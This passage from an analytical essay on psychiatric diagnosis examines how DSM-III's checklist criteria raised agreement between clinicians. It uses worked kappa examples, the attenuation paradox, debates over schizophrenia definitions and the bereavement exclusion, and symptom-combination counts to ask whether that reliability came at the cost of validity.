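This result gave psychiatrists a good reason to work on reliability first. Suppose a perfectly reliable diagnosis would have a correlation of 0.40 with response to a drug. Researchers would expect to observe a correlation of only 0.26 if the diagnosis had a reliability of 0.43, and 0.38 if it had a reliability of 0.90. They would need about twice as many patients to detect the weaker correlation. Errors in measuring the outcome lower the observed correlation further. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) derives the result for essay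 marks, where the correlation can be at most the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If a diagnosis had a reliability of 0.57 and a rating of recovery had one of 0.70, this limit would be 0.63.

The formula implies an improvement only if the more reliable procedure still measures the same thing. The subtitle of *Robert Spitzer's legacy* (Tyrer, 2018), "agreement is halfway to truth", expresses the hopeful view of reliability without this condition. "True score" is a misleading name for the average score a procedure gives, whether or not the procedure is any good, so for the examiners who grade essays by counting words, an essay's true score is its length.

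Reliability sets a ceiling for validity, but a procedure's validity can be below that ceiling. A less reliable procedure can therefore be more valid than a more reliable one, if the second falls far enough below its ceiling. *Moving towards ICD-11 and DSM-V* states correctly that the ceiling exists, but is mistaken in adding that lower reliability means lower validity.

### A worked example

In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 patients have a certain condition. Two clinicians first diagnose everyone by judgment, and each independently detects 80% of the cases and correctly rules out the condition in 90% of the other patients.

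Among the 200 cases, both clinicians say yes to 128 (0.8 × 0.8 × 200), both say no to 8, and they disagree about 64. Among the other 800 patients, both wrongly say yes to 8 (0.1 × 0.1 × 800), both say no to 648, and they disagree about 144. They agree on 792 of the 1,000 patients.

The clinic then adopts a checklist with a single item, a visible sign found in 50% of cases and 20% of other patients. The sign is therefore present in 260 patients, of whom 100 are cases and 160 are not. Each clinician independently reads the sign correctly 98% of the time. They disagree only when exactly one of them misreads it, which happens with about 39 patients (2 × 0.98 × 0.02 × 1,000).

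| | Judgment | Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 136 | 250 |
| Both say no | 656 | 711 |
| They disagree | 208 | 39 |
| Observed agreement | 79.2% | 96.1% |
| Chance agreement | 63.5% | 60.6% |
| Kappa | 0.43 | 0.90 |
| Cases each clinician detects, out of 200 | 160 | 100 |
| Other people each clinician labels, out of 800 | 80 | 170 |

Kappa has more than doubled, but each clinician now misses 100 cases instead of 40 and wrongly labels about 170 people instead of 80. To express this as a correlation with the truth, take the share of patients who have both the label and the condition, subtract the share we would expect by chance, and divide by a term that puts the result on a scale from −1 to 1:

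- Judgment: (0.16 − 0.24 × 0.20) / √(0.24 × 0.76 × 0.20 × 0.80) = 0.66
- Checklist: (0.10 − 0.27 × 0.20) / √(0.27 × 0.73 × 0.20 × 0.80) = 0.26

The square-root rule holds in both cases. For judgment, it limits validity to 0.66, and the clinicians reach that limit because all their errors are random. For the checklist, the limit is 0.95, but the clinicians' validity is far lower because they are measuring the sign almost perfectly and the sign is only weakly related to the condition. With the checklist, each clinician diagnoses 73% of the patients correctly, compared with about 80% for someone who told all 1,000 patients that they didn't have the condition.

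The example shows that kappa can rise a lot while validity falls a lot. A real committee would be unlikely to choose such a poor sign deliberately, so the example can't show how often this happens. But a committee that wants agreement has a reason to favor whatever is easiest to check. *Psychiatry's contribution to the public stereotype of schizophrenia* suggests that psychiatrists did this when they defined schizophrenia largely by hallucinations and delusions.

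### Random errors and shared errors

Diagnosis by judgment would be more accurate with more clinicians, because colleagues who didn't make a given mistake would usually outvote the one who did. If three clinicians vote and the majority decides, they will detect about 90% of cases and correctly rule out the disorder in 97% of other people. The correlation between diagnosis and truth will rise from 0.66 with one clinician to 0.87 with three and 0.94 with five.

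Voting hardly helps the clinicians who use the checklist. It corrects their occasional misreadings of the sign, but they will still miss the 100 cases without the sign and wrongly diagnose the 160 non-cases who have it. However many clinicians vote, the correlation between their majority diagnosis and the truth can't exceed about 0.27. Ellis (2023), in *The Spearman-Brown Formula and Reliabilities of Random Test Forms*, proves that under fairly general conditions reliability approaches 1 as a test gets longer, provided the errors are independent. Averaging more raters has the same effect, but even perfect reliability doesn't correct the errors they make by all following the same bad rule.

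Real clinicians' judgments are less independent than those in the example. Tian and colleagues point out that raters who assess the same patients tend to make correlated decisions, and that training can affect how strong the correlation is. Most of the American psychiatrists who watched Kendell's film of the young man diagnosed schizophrenia, and adding more Americans with the same training would not have brought the group closer to the British view. In a similar case from Boberg's study, more doctors chose obsessive-compulsive disorder than schizophrenia, the reference diagnosis, so a vote among many such doctors would probably have gone against the reference.

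Shared errors can also mislead researchers who estimate accuracy from agreement. In the example, the kappa for clinicians using judgment is the square of their correlation with the truth. A researcher who knew that their errors were independent could therefore take the square root of kappa to find that correlation, without knowing who was ill. For clinicians using the checklist, the same calculation would give 0.95, when the true correlation is 0.26.

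Medical researchers use more elaborate versions of this calculation when they have several imperfect tests and no definitive one. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods*, which compares ways of detecting a genetic variant, warns that the calculation will overstate accuracy if the tests tend to make the same errors. The researchers found no convincing evidence of shared errors among their laboratory methods. Clinicians who learned from the same manual are much more likely than those methods to share errors.

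Agreement is therefore better evidence when the raters have less in common. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on how researchers label educational data, suggests that when raters from different teaching backgrounds agree about something difficult to judge, they have probably found an unusually clear example. By the same reasoning, a diagnosis deserves more confidence when a psychoanalyst and a biological psychiatrist agree on it than when two graduates of the same program do.

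### The attenuation paradox

A similar problem can arise when psychologists choose questions for a test or psychiatrists choose symptoms for a checklist.

Random error weakens correlations, an effect psychologists call "attenuation". Reducing the error normally strengthens the correlation. In *The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory* (1954), Jane Loevinger examined why a test can become less valid as its questions become more consistent with each other.

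Suppose a test has 20 questions, half of the people who take it get any given question right, and their ability follows a bell curve. If the questions correlate at about 0.23 with each other, the test's reliability will be about 0.86, and scores will correlate at about 0.92 with ability. If the questions correlate perfectly, the last 19 add nothing to the first, and everyone will score either 0 or 20. Reliability will be perfect, but the correlation with ability will fall to 0.80, because the test only separates the top half from the bottom half.

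Test designers often discard questions that don't fit well with the others, which makes answers more consistent but can narrow what the test covers. *The Road to Hell Is Paved With Good Intentions* (Steger, Jankowsky and colleagues, 2022) describes this paradox. If the designers of a depression questionnaire keep the questions about sadness, tearfulness and hopelessness and drop the one about poor appetite, the answers will be more consistent, but the questionnaire will miss part of the illness.

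Smits and colleagues demonstrated the conflict with ten questions from a depression questionnaire that 242 patients had answered. They chose five questions to make the answers as consistent as possible, and five to predict whether a structured interview would lead to a diagnosis of depression. Only one question appeared in both sets. The consistent set scored 0.80 on Cronbach's alpha, a common estimate of reliability, and correlated 0.33 with the diagnosis. The predictive set scored only 0.63 on alpha but correlated 0.40 with the diagnosis, as high as the full 20-question version. It included the question with the weakest individual correlation with the diagnosis, apparently because that question added information the others lacked.

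The difference between 0.33 and 0.40 is small, and some of it may be chance, since the researchers seem to have chosen and tested the questions on the same patients. Smits and colleagues point out that alpha underestimates the reliability of a varied questionnaire, so the predictive set may be more reliable than it looks. They think this explains the paradox, but it can't be the whole explanation, because in the 20-question example alpha is accurate and validity still falls as reliability rises.

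Psychometricians still disagree about how to weigh reliability when judging validity. One checklist for evaluating questionnaires says they can't be valid unless researchers have shown them to be reliable. *To Check or Not to Check?* objects that raising reliability can lower validity, especially when a questionnaire covers several facets of what it measures.

### Yes-or-no ratings

In *Reliability and Validity in Binary Ratings* (1978), the behaviour geneticists Gregory Carey and Irving Gottesman applied this kind of argument to psychiatric diagnosis. They argued that psychiatrists often misunderstood how reliability relates to validity in yes-or-no ratings, and that making such a rating more reliable could make it less valid.

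A yes-or-no rating can be wrong in two ways, and a change that reduces one kind of error may increase the other. Suppose only 50 of 1,000 patients have a condition, and two clinicians again each detect it in 80% of those patients and correctly rule it out in 90% of the others. They will disagree about 187 patients, of whom 171 don't have the condition. The easiest way to raise kappa is therefore to make the criteria stricter. If each clinician correctly rules out the condition in 99% of the patients without it but detects only 50% of the cases, kappa rises from 0.20 to 0.34, but each clinician misses 25 cases instead of 10.

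The correlation with the truth also rises, from 0.45 to 0.59, because there are far fewer false alarms. A researcher recruiting patients for a genetic study would probably welcome the change, but a clinic screening for suicide risk would not, because a patient it missed could die. Whether the stricter criteria are more valid depends on what the diagnosis is for, so kappa and the correlation are not enough to determine it.

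### When a checklist improves both

Defenders of explicit criteria can fairly reply that the one-item checklist was a bad one. Suppose the clinicians look for three signs, each present in 80% of cases and 10% of everyone else, and diagnose the condition when they find at least two. If the signs occur independently within each group, and the clinicians again read each sign correctly 98% of the time, kappa will be 0.92 and the correlation with the truth will be 0.84, both much higher than when the clinicians relied on judgment.

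The signs have to provide different information. If all three always appeared together, the clinicians would in effect be counting one sign three times. Kappa would rise further, to 0.99, but the correlation with the truth would fall to 0.65, slightly lower than under judgment.

Under the square-root rule, a label's correlation with the truth is the product of two terms, the square root of the label's reliability and the correlation between the truth and whatever the procedure consistently measures. A checklist improves validity if the gain in the first term outweighs any loss in the second. When kappa rises from 0.43 to 0.90, the first term rises from 0.66 to 0.95. In the example, the second term was 1 under judgment, so it could fall to about 0.69 before the checklist lowered validity. The second term is 0.27 for the single sign and 0.87 for the three independent signs.

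Replacing clinicians' judgment with a checklist sacrifices less validity if that judgment was poor. Before DSM-III, psychiatrists who relied on an unproven theory of unconscious conflict may have made shared errors as well as random ones, and a list of observable symptoms could have reduced both.

The diagnosis of alcohol dependence suggests that psychiatrists don't always have to give up validity to get agreement. From 1987 the DSM based its criteria for dependence on a published theory, in which physical and psychological processes make drinking less and less responsive to its consequences. According to *Classification of Alcohol Use Disorders*, studies of the DSM-IV version almost always found kappas above 0.70, and its validity was good. Alcohol abuse, which clinicians could diagnose only in people who didn't meet the criteria for dependence, had lower reliability and validity. This doesn't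 prove that the theory was responsible, because dependence may simply be easier to recognise.

Test designers can also aim for both consistency and breadth from the start. Steger and colleagues assembled three 75-question tests of health knowledge from the same pool of questions, one for consistency, one for breadth and one for a balance of the two, and concluded that a good compromise was possible. They assessed breadth indirectly, by looking for questions that had low correlations with each other within each of five areas of knowledge, with a spread of correlations similar to that in the full pool. Three raters had already sorted the questions into those areas, which came from the researchers' definition of health knowledge. A committee defining schizophrenia has no such list of areas that its criteria should cover.

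The committee also can't calculate the second term of the formula directly, because it doesn't know which patients truly have the condition. But it can compare two definitions using a validator. Suppose a family history of the illness correlates at 0.40 with the condition and has no other connection with the diagnosis. Labels from the judgment procedure would then correlate at about 0.26 with family history (0.66 × 0.40), and labels from the one-item checklist at about 0.10. The committee could see from this difference that the judgment procedure was more valid, even though it was less reliable.

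The comparison would mislead if the validator were related to the checklist for some other reason. For example, length of illness is related to DSM-III's checklist for schizophrenia because the checklist requires at least six months of illness.

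## What did the checklists leave out or misclassify?

To show that DSM-III made diagnosis less valid, a critic would need to diagnose the same patients by the old and new methods and find that the old diagnoses did better against some validator. Critics have rarely had such evidence and have mostly pointed to specific faults instead. They say that the checklists favoured easily observed symptoms, ignored what had happened to the patient, and gave the same diagnosis to people with little in common. They also say that equally precise sets of criteria picked out different patients. Any of these faults could make a diagnosis less valid than it might be, but psychiatrists before 1980 may have done no better.

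### Schizophrenia's most visible symptoms

The Swiss psychiatrist Eugen Bleuler, who introduced the term "schizophrenia" in 1908, thought the illness was essentially a loss of coherence in thinking and feeling. A patient's ideas might no longer follow from one another, or a patient might laugh while describing a death. Bleuler called such disturbances basic symptoms. He called hallucinations and delusions accessory because a patient could have the illness without them. *Psychiatry's contribution to the public stereotype of schizophrenia* connects his interest in subtle signs with the twelve years he ran a hospital, often spending 14 to 16 hours a day with his patients and speaking their dialect.

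In 1939 the German psychiatrist Kurt Schneider took nearly the opposite approach. To help general practitioners, who often missed schizophrenia, he listed a few "first-rank symptoms" that they could identify without much difficulty. All were hallucinations or delusions, such as hearing voices comment on one's actions. Schneider wrote that the list was only for diagnosis and implied no theory of the illness.

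His list suited researchers who wanted reliable criteria. The Research Diagnostic Criteria required two of eight symptoms and DSM-III only one of six, and all but one symptom on each list were hallucinations or delusions. Seymour Kety, a leading researcher on the biology of schizophrenia, wrote that the new syndrome "is not schizophrenia," though he conceded that clinicians would agree more often about such symptoms and thought that patients who had them might respond better to treatment.

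Kety assumed that earlier psychiatrists were right about what schizophrenia is, which nobody had shown. Studies that checked the first-rank symptoms against validators provide better evidence. *Competing Definitions of Schizophrenia* (2007), a review of 92 studies that compared definitions on the same patients, concludes that these symptoms are not associated with a family history of schizophrenia or a poor outcome. They resemble the single sign in the invented checklist, which clinicians could read almost perfectly but which was only weakly related to the condition.

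DSM-III's criteria included more than Schneider's symptoms, though. The sixth item was incoherent speech or markedly loosened associations, which had been Bleuler's central sign, but it counted only if the patient also had another disturbance such as flat emotion. The manual also required six months of illness and a decline in functioning, and it excluded many patients with a prominent mood disorder. Later editions gave somewhat more weight to disordered thinking and inactivity.

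*The predictive validity of a diagnosis of schizophrenia* compares how well four whole definitions of schizophrenia, applied to 99 patients in their first episode of psychosis, predicted the patients' condition 13 years later. ICD-9, which describes disorders in paragraphs much as DSM-II did, predicted disability fairly well but not symptoms. The operational criteria in DSM-III-R and ICD-10 predicted long-term outcome well. Catego S+, a diagnosis that a computer program makes largely from first-rank symptoms, had no predictive value.

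This is close to the comparison of old and new diagnoses that critics would need, and it favours the new ones. Part of the result may be circular, because DSM-III-R's six-month rule selects patients who are less likely to recover quickly. But ICD-10 requires only one month of symptoms, and it did well too. The study had fewer than 100 patients and used one kind of validator, so it can't show that the newer criteria are better in general, but it makes it hard to argue that checklists made psychiatrists worse at predicting how a patient with schizophrenia would fare.

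It is also unclear how well psychiatrists had used Bleuler's basic symptoms. *Psychiatry's contribution to the public stereotype of schizophrenia* describes their demotion as a loss but notes that they were hard to assess reliably, partly because psychiatrists' descriptions of them mixed observation with interpretation. DSM-II still gave them some weight, and under it the New York hospitals in the US–UK project diagnosed schizophrenia in 62% of their patients.

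Psychiatrists may have had another reason, besides agreement, for preferring hallucinations and delusions. The antipsychotic drugs they began to use in the 1950s worked mainly against those symptoms and could make withdrawal and inactivity worse. Psychiatrists may have come to see the symptoms they could treat as the important ones.

### The decline of careful description

Nancy Andreasen, an American psychiatrist who had served on the DSM-III task force, was more worried about what the manual had done to psychiatrists. She explains in *DSM and the Death of Phenomenology in America* (Andreasen, 2006) that the task force thought of the criteria as "gatekeepers", the minimum a clinician needed to make a diagnosis, and never meant them as full descriptions of an illness. According to the manual's introduction, clinicians would invariably need more information about the patient than the criteria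 covered.

Few readers seem to have taken the advice. The DSM became the main textbook in many training programmes, and examiners tested whether students knew the criteria. In Andreasen's account, students stopped learning about symptoms that the criteria left out, and clinicians often took a patient's history by just going through the checklist. The Feighner group, for instance, had dropped constipation from its list for depression. That was sensible in a list meant to separate depressed people from others, but a doctor who has learned only the list may not think to ask a depressed patient about constipation.

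Even an accurate checklist could have this effect on teaching. The damage would appear later, when psychiatrists needed to revise the criteria. To do that, they need clinicians to notice when patients keep describing an experience that isn't on the list, and clinicians who ask only about the listed symptoms are unlikely to notice.

Andreasen's claim that the DSM "sacrificed" validity for reliability is less well supported. She argued from long experience and gave no figures on what trainees knew before and after 1980. Her own history of the period suggests that most American psychiatrists did little careful description even before then. For 30 or 40 years nearly all the leaders of the profession were psychoanalysts, who taught that a clinician should discount what patients reported and look for what lay beneath it. The older descriptive tradition survived at a few institutions, including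 Washington University and the Iowa Psychiatric Hospital. DSM-II was 38 pages long and DSM-III had 295 pages on the disorders, so the typical trainee in 1981 probably read more about symptoms than one in 1975.

The decline she describes is more plausible for psychiatrists who would otherwise have trained in that older tradition. *Phenomenology and the interpretation of psychopathological experience* similarly complains that the operational manuals "radically abridged" what clinicians had known. A December 2025 commentary in Psychiatric Times still cited Andreasen's lecture and described American psychiatry as uninformed about what people experience in psychiatric states. These are the judgments of people who know the field well, but none of them measures the loss.

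### Grief and the missing context

DSM-II called depressive neurosis an "excessive" reaction to a conflict or loss. Nesse and Stein (2012), in *Towards a genuinely medical model for psychiatric nosology*, ask whether depression after the loss of a favourite cat is excessive. Clinicians would disagree, and the easiest way to make them agree is to delete the word "excessive" and count symptoms.

Jerome Wakefield, a scholar of social work and psychiatry at New York University, has argued for decades that this is a mistake. He defines a mental disorder as a harmful dysfunction, meaning that a mental mechanism has failed to do what it evolved to do and the failure harms the person. Sadness after a loss is painful, but the mechanism that produces it may be working normally. To tell, a clinician has to find out what happened to the patient and judge whether the reaction fits. Clinicians often disagree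 about that, and they agree more easily about whether someone has slept badly for two weeks.

If a committee drops the hard judgment about whether a dysfunction is present and keeps the easier one about symptoms, clinicians will agree more often but will also diagnose disorders in some people who are reacting normally. Every clinician who follows the criteria will make the same error, so a reliability study won't detect it. Wakefield's argument is a particular problem for DSM-III, because the manual's definition of mental disorder refers to a dysfunction but its checklist for depression doesn't require one.

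The checklist for major depression made an exception for bereavement, but Iglewicz, Seay and colleagues (2013) note in *The removal of the bereavement exclusion in the DSM-5* that it made none for any other misfortune. A woman whose husband had left her would therefore be diagnosed with major depression for symptoms that might have counted as grief if he had died.

In 1994, DSM-IV made the exception more precise. It excluded depression in the first two months after a death unless the patient was suicidal, psychotic, slowed down, preoccupied with worthlessness, or functioning very poorly. Two clinicians could now agree that the widow who is still depressed four months after her husband's death had major depression, provided she met the other criteria. But the two-month limit was a convention, and her grief did not become a different kind of condition when she passed it.

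Psychiatrists could treat losses consistently by either extending the bereavement exclusion or abolishing it. Wakefield and his colleagues proposed extending it to other severe losses. The psychiatrist Kenneth Kendler and others wanted to abolish it, arguing that depression after a death looks like any other depression and that more exclusions would cause confusion and reduce reliability. Nesse and Stein predicted that abolishing it would make diagnosis more reliable "at a cost not only to validity, but also to common sense". The American Psychiatric Association abolished it in DSM-5 in 2013.

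Wakefield had some evidence that the wording of the exclusion mattered. Discover's *Depressed or Bereaved* describes how his team sorted 156 people from a national survey who had become depressed after a death into normal and complicated grief, first by DSM-III-R's rules and then by DSM-IV's. Nesse and Stein report that the team concluded DSM-IV's narrower exclusion was less valid than the one it replaced.

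Other researchers tested whether people who had the excluded episodes were less likely to become depressed again than people who had ordinary major depression, as would be expected if the episodes were normal grief. Several analyses of large American surveys found that they were. The psychiatrist Pies (2014), who defended removing the exclusion, objected that the researchers had not matched the two groups for severity, duration or impairment. The excluded episodes were short and relatively mild by definition, so their mildness might explain the lower risk.

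That objection is fair, but it leaves an awkward possibility for the DSM. Suppose researchers compared the excluded episodes with equally brief and mild ones that followed a divorce or had no obvious trigger, and found the same low risk in both. Bereavement would then deserve no special exemption, but only because the criteria also led to diagnoses for many other people whose sadness would pass without returning. Wakefield's view is close to this.

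Pies preferred a study by Hamdan and colleagues, who followed bereaved and non-bereaved young people for about five years. The 42 who became depressed within two months of a parent's death were similar in severity, duration and risk of recurrence to two comparison groups of 30. One group became depressed at least a year after a parent's death, and the other was depressed but not bereaved. But the groups were so small that even recurrence rates of 30% and 50% would not differ significantly. The study also seems to have included everyone whose depression began soon after the death, whether or not DSM-IV would have excluded them. Similarities between bereaved patients as a whole and other patients can't show that the mildest bereaved patients had a disorder.

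One group of researchers analysed a national survey and recommended abolishing the exclusion. A reply, *Study Data Support the Validity of the Major Depression Bereavement Exclusion* (2013), argued that the same results supported the exclusion. According to *The Bereavement Exclusion Debate in the DSM-5*, the participants disagreed about which studies were relevant, and also about values, since they drew the line between normal and abnormal in different places.

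The best argument for removing the exclusion is about the harm that mistakes could do. Pies puts the suicide rate in major depression at about 4% and points out that patients don't always admit to suicidal thoughts, so a doctor who relied on DSM-IV's exceptions could miss someone in danger. A person with severe insomnia, great weight loss and poor concentration might not have met any of the exceptions. He also expected few wrong diagnoses, because only 0.5% of people in one large survey met the criteria for depression that the exclusion would cover. DSM-5 doesn't require a clinician to diagnose depression or prescribe a drug, and a footnote describes how grief differs from depression. For instance, grieving people usually keep their self-esteem.

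These are good reasons for a doctor to take a grieving patient seriously, but they don't show that the patient has a disorder. Under the footnote, the clinician must again make the judgment that the checklist was supposed to make unnecessary. *Mental, behavioral and neurodevelopmental disorders in the ICD-11* reports that the World Health Organization's current manual still excludes depression that bereavement explains better. So whether a recently widowed patient has a mental disorder may depend on which of the two official manuals the doctor uses.

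The complaint that the checklists left out context comes closest to showing that psychiatrists gave up something valuable to reach agreement. Under DSM-II, clinicians were supposed to judge whether a reaction was excessive for its cause. DSM-III dropped this instruction for depression after any loss except a death. But context was not removed everywhere. Nesse and Stein cite a count in which 61% of later DSM diagnoses had some criterion that refers to it. How much accuracy was lost is also uncertain, because nobody knows how well psychiatrists had judged which reactions were excessive. If they had mostly guessed, the word "excessive" did little to protect grieving people from a diagnosis.

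### How many kinds of depression?

Since 1987 the DSM has listed nine symptoms of major depression and required at least five, which must include low mood or loss of interest. To count the combinations that qualify, first count all the ways to have five or more of nine symptoms:

126 + 84 + 36 + 9 + 1 = 256

The terms are the numbers of ways to have exactly five, six, seven, eight and nine symptoms. Some of these combinations include neither low mood nor loss of interest, so all their symptoms come from the other seven. There are 21 + 7 + 1 = 29 of those, which leaves 227 combinations that count as major depression.

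Two patients diagnosed with major depression must share at least one of the nine listed symptoms, because each must have at least five. But the DSM counts opposites as one symptom, so the only one they share may be disturbed sleep, with one patient sleeping too little and the other too much. Nesse and Stein can therefore say that two people with major depression may share no specific symptom.

Real patients vary a great deal in their symptoms. In *Depression Is Not a Consistent Syndrome*, Eiko Fried and Randolph Nesse (2015) examined 3,703 outpatients at the start of a large treatment trial and found 1,030 different symptom profiles. This is more than the 227 combinations that meet the DSM criteria because their questionnaire separated symptoms that the DSM combines, such as sleeping too little and sleeping too much. About half of the profiles occurred in only one patient, and the most common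 occurred in only 1.8% of patients. Patients with similar severity varied just as much. Fried and Nesse concluded that the results cast doubt on whether major depression is one consistent syndrome.

Post-traumatic stress disorder has far more possible combinations of symptoms, because the patient needs a minimum number from each of several groups. Isaac Galatzer-Levy and Richard Bryant counted them in *636,120 Ways to Have Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* (2013). DSM-5 requires at least one of five symptoms of re-experiencing the trauma, one of two of avoidance, two of seven changes in mood and thinking, and two of six signs of heightened arousal. There are 31, 3, 120 and 57 ways to meet these requirements, which multiply to 636,120 combinations. The same calculation for DSM-IV gives 79,794.

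The number of symptom combinations that qualify for a diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder rose eightfold from DSM-IV to DSM-5. This mostly reflects how many items a committee puts on its list, since patients' symptoms presumably did not become that much more varied between editions. The number also doesn't predict disagreement between clinicians, as the disorder had one of the highest kappas in the DSM-5 field trials.

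Variety in patients' symptoms doesn't by itself show that a diagnosis is invalid. Suppose a single illness with a single cause gives each patient each of the nine depressive symptoms independently with a probability of 70%. In a sample of 3,700 diagnosed patients, nearly all 227 qualifying combinations would turn up, and the most common one, all nine symptoms, would account for only about 5% of patients. Splitting some symptoms in two, as Fried and Nesse's questionnaire did, would make every profile rarer. Requiring all nine symptoms for a diagnosis would give every diagnosed patient the same profile, but it would miss 96% of the people with the illness. Nesse and Stein add that doctors in other specialties accept syndromes with several causes and blurry boundaries.

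The variety is harmful if patients with different profiles have different illnesses. A drug that helps 80% of one half of the patients and 20% of the other half will help 50% overall, and a trial that records only the diagnosis won't show which patients to treat. To find out whether this is happening, researchers have to compare the profiles against validators rather than just count the profiles.

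Counting also assumes that each symptom is a single thing, which *Rethinking psychiatric symptoms* disputes. It examines researchers' questionnaires for anhedonia, the inability to feel interest or pleasure, and argues that the same person could count as anhedonic on one scale but not on another. The psychologist Loren Chapman and his colleagues designed their scales to eliminate the effects of depression, so someone who lost all pleasure in life during a depressive episode might qualify on a scale meant for depressed patients but not on Chapman's.

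Researchers who want to drop the DSM's diagnoses and study symptoms instead may still bring the old categories along in their questionnaires. The paper's argument rests on the history of the scales, and it doesn't estimate how many people the scales classify differently, so the size of the problem is still unknown.

None of this shows that psychiatrists' diagnoses became less valid in 1980. DSM-II's entry for depressive neurosis required no particular symptoms beyond depression itself, so it allowed at least as much variety, though nobody could count it. Nesse and Stein say that operational criteria mostly "revealed" such problems rather than caused them, and for depression they are probably right.

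### Precise rulebooks that disagree

By the late 1970s psychiatrists had written many sets of criteria for schizophrenia, and researchers began to apply several of them to the same patients. Brockington (1992), in *Schizophrenia*, gives the results for 250 consecutive admissions to a British hospital in the US–UK project:

| Who or what made the diagnosis | Patients with schizophrenia, out of 250 |
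|---|---|
| Hospital staff | 85 |
| The project's psychiatrists | 65 |
| Catego computer program | 55 |
| Research Diagnostic Criteria | 28 |
| DSM-III | 19 |

Catego always gives the same answer for the same symptom ratings, yet it found almost three times as many cases as DSM-III. Even if all 19 DSM-III patients were among Catego's 55, the kappa between the two would be only 0.45. The kappa between DSM-III and the hospital staff could be at most 0.28. A study in which two clinicians both used DSM-III, or both used Catego, would have missed this disagreement.

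Hospital staff had diagnosed schizophrenia in 163 patients in the project's corresponding Brooklyn group. Brockington points out that, if the two groups were alike, the number of people with schizophrenia had fallen from 163 to 19 in 15 years while psychiatrists kept using the same word. Some of that narrowing was surely an improvement, because many of the Brooklyn patients probably had mania or depression, and a stricter definition made them more likely to get lithium. The benefit of going from 28 patients to 19 is less clear.

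*Definitions of schizophrenia* (Brockington, Kendell and Leff, 1978), published two years before DSM-III, could have helped with that choice. It compared ten definitions on their reliability, agreement with each other, and ability to predict patients' later condition. Some, including Feighner's, were too strict. Others, including Schneider's, were weak predictors of patients' clinical and social state. Four did relatively well and agreed with each other somewhat better: Catego, Spitzer's Research Diagnostic Criteria, Gabriel Langfeldt's definition, and William Carpenter's. DSM-III nevertheless adopted a six-month rule like Feighner's.

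The evidence was less decisive than this suggests. Catego was among the better definitions in 1978, but its S+ diagnosis predicted nothing in the later 13-year follow-up study. The two studies had different patients and may not have used the same Catego categories. A committee that chose criteria based on one study's results might have chosen differently after the next.

*Competing Definitions of Schizophrenia* found that patients who met most of the definitions were more severely ill but did not form a clearly more valid group. Agreement among definitions is weak evidence of validity if they borrowed their items from each other, just as a vote among clinicians is weak evidence if they all learned the same bad rule.

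This disagreement predates operational criteria. The American and British psychiatrists who watched Kendell's film of the young man were already using different definitions, and researchers had to run an international study to discover this. Brockington thinks explicit criteria made such disagreements easier to measure but did not resolve them. So the rival rulebooks are evidence that nobody had established the validity of schizophrenia as a diagnosis, but they don't show that it had once been more valid.

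Brockington blames the concept of schizophrenia more than the criteria. He argues that it combines at least three separate ideas: a lasting decline in emotion and will, a loss of control over one's own thoughts, and elaborate systems of delusion. Many patients have one without the others. If he is right, the committee needed to decide which of the three it wanted to measure before any comparison of checklists, however careful, could identify the correct one.

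## Did reliable criteria lead to valid diagnoses?

DSM-III's defenders expected research to settle questions like Brockington's. Once clinicians agreed on a definition, researchers would study the patients who met it, and later committees would revise the definition based on the results.

Four psychiatrists argued about the manual in *A Debate on DSM-III* (*American Journal of Psychiatry*, 1984). Klerman and Spitzer defended it, and George Vaillant and Robert Michels argued against it. According to *Future DSM Plans Overlook Core Problem of Validity* (Ghaemi and Ruffalo, 2026), the manual's leaders conceded that research had not validated most of the diagnoses, but argued that later studies could correct them if the definitions were clear. Vaillant disliked the manual's search for rules that suited "the cold binary logic of computer science". He had followed a group of men from college into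 middle age, and he thought the manual paid too much attention to a patient's present symptoms and too little to how the person's life had unfolded.

Vaillant's complaint fits depression better than schizophrenia. DSM-III let clinicians diagnose depression after two weeks but required six months of illness for schizophrenia. The committee also considered validity when writing the criteria. It separated schizophrenia from briefer illnesses with the same symptoms because Robins and Guze had found differences in outcome and family history. But nobody had evidence for setting the cutoff at six months, as Hyman (2010) points out in *The Diagnosis of Mental Disorders*.

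The plan sometimes worked. DSM-III had split alcoholism into abuse and dependence. Studies later found that the symptoms of both lay along a single scale of severity, and DSM-5 merged the two diagnoses in 2013. DSM-5 also dropped the traditional types of schizophrenia, such as paranoid and catatonic, partly because patients often moved from one type to another. But most of the major diagnoses changed little. For example, nearly all of the symptoms of depression in Feighner's 1972 criteria were still in DSM-5.

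### Why the revisions stalled

Steven Hyman directed the National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), the main American government funder of psychiatric research, from 1996 to 2001. He found that the panels reviewing grant applications almost always required researchers to use DSM criteria, and that journals generally did too. Reviewers often judged even animal studies by how closely the animals resembled a DSM disorder. Most researchers knew the categories were provisional, but the categories still controlled which questions they could ask, a situation Hyman called an "epistemic prison".

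Suppose a researcher suspects that panic disorder, phobias and post-traumatic stress disorder are all forms of one disorder of fear. To test this, she must recruit people with any of these problems, including some who fall just short of every diagnosis, and see whether the differences between them follow the official boundaries. Reviewers who insist on DSM criteria will prefer a study that compares panic disorder patients with healthy volunteers. After 20 years of such studies, the next committee will still have almost no evidence about whether panic disorder is part of a broader disorder of fear, despite knowing a great deal about panic disorder itself.

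The manual also influenced which treatments companies developed. Much of the lasting disability in schizophrenia comes from poor memory and difficulty controlling one's thoughts, which existing drugs barely improve. The DSM-IV criteria didn't mention these problems. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treated the criteria as the profession's consensus, so it held that it could not by itself recognise cognitive symptoms as a target for new drugs. Hyman's institute, the FDA, academics and drug companies had to hold a series of special meetings before a company could seek approval for such a drug.

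*Distinguishing Between the Validity and Utility of Psychiatric Diagnoses* (Kendell and Jablensky, 2003) separates three demands that funders and journals tended to make together: that researchers define their patients explicitly, that they define them by a pattern of symptoms, and that they use the official definition. The first is necessary because nobody can repeat a study without an explicit definition. The second makes sense for a drug trial, but a study of causes might do better to select people by a single symptom or a memory test. The third is rarely justified, because researchers are most likely to discover the official definition's faults by trying others. DSM-III's defenders had good arguments for explicit definitions, but a definition can be explicit without being official or based on a pattern of symptoms.

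Using only official definitions can also weaken the evidence researchers collect. In the lecture *DSM and Diagnostic Validity*, Nassir Ghaemi, a psychiatrist who teaches at Harvard and works for the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb, argues that this happens in research on genes and treatments. Suppose 10% of healthy people carry a certain gene variant, as do 20% of people with one illness and 10% of people with another that looks the same. A study of people with the first illness would need about 200 patients and as many healthy volunteers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If half the patients had the second illness instead, only 15% of the patients would carry the variant, and the study would need about 680 of them.

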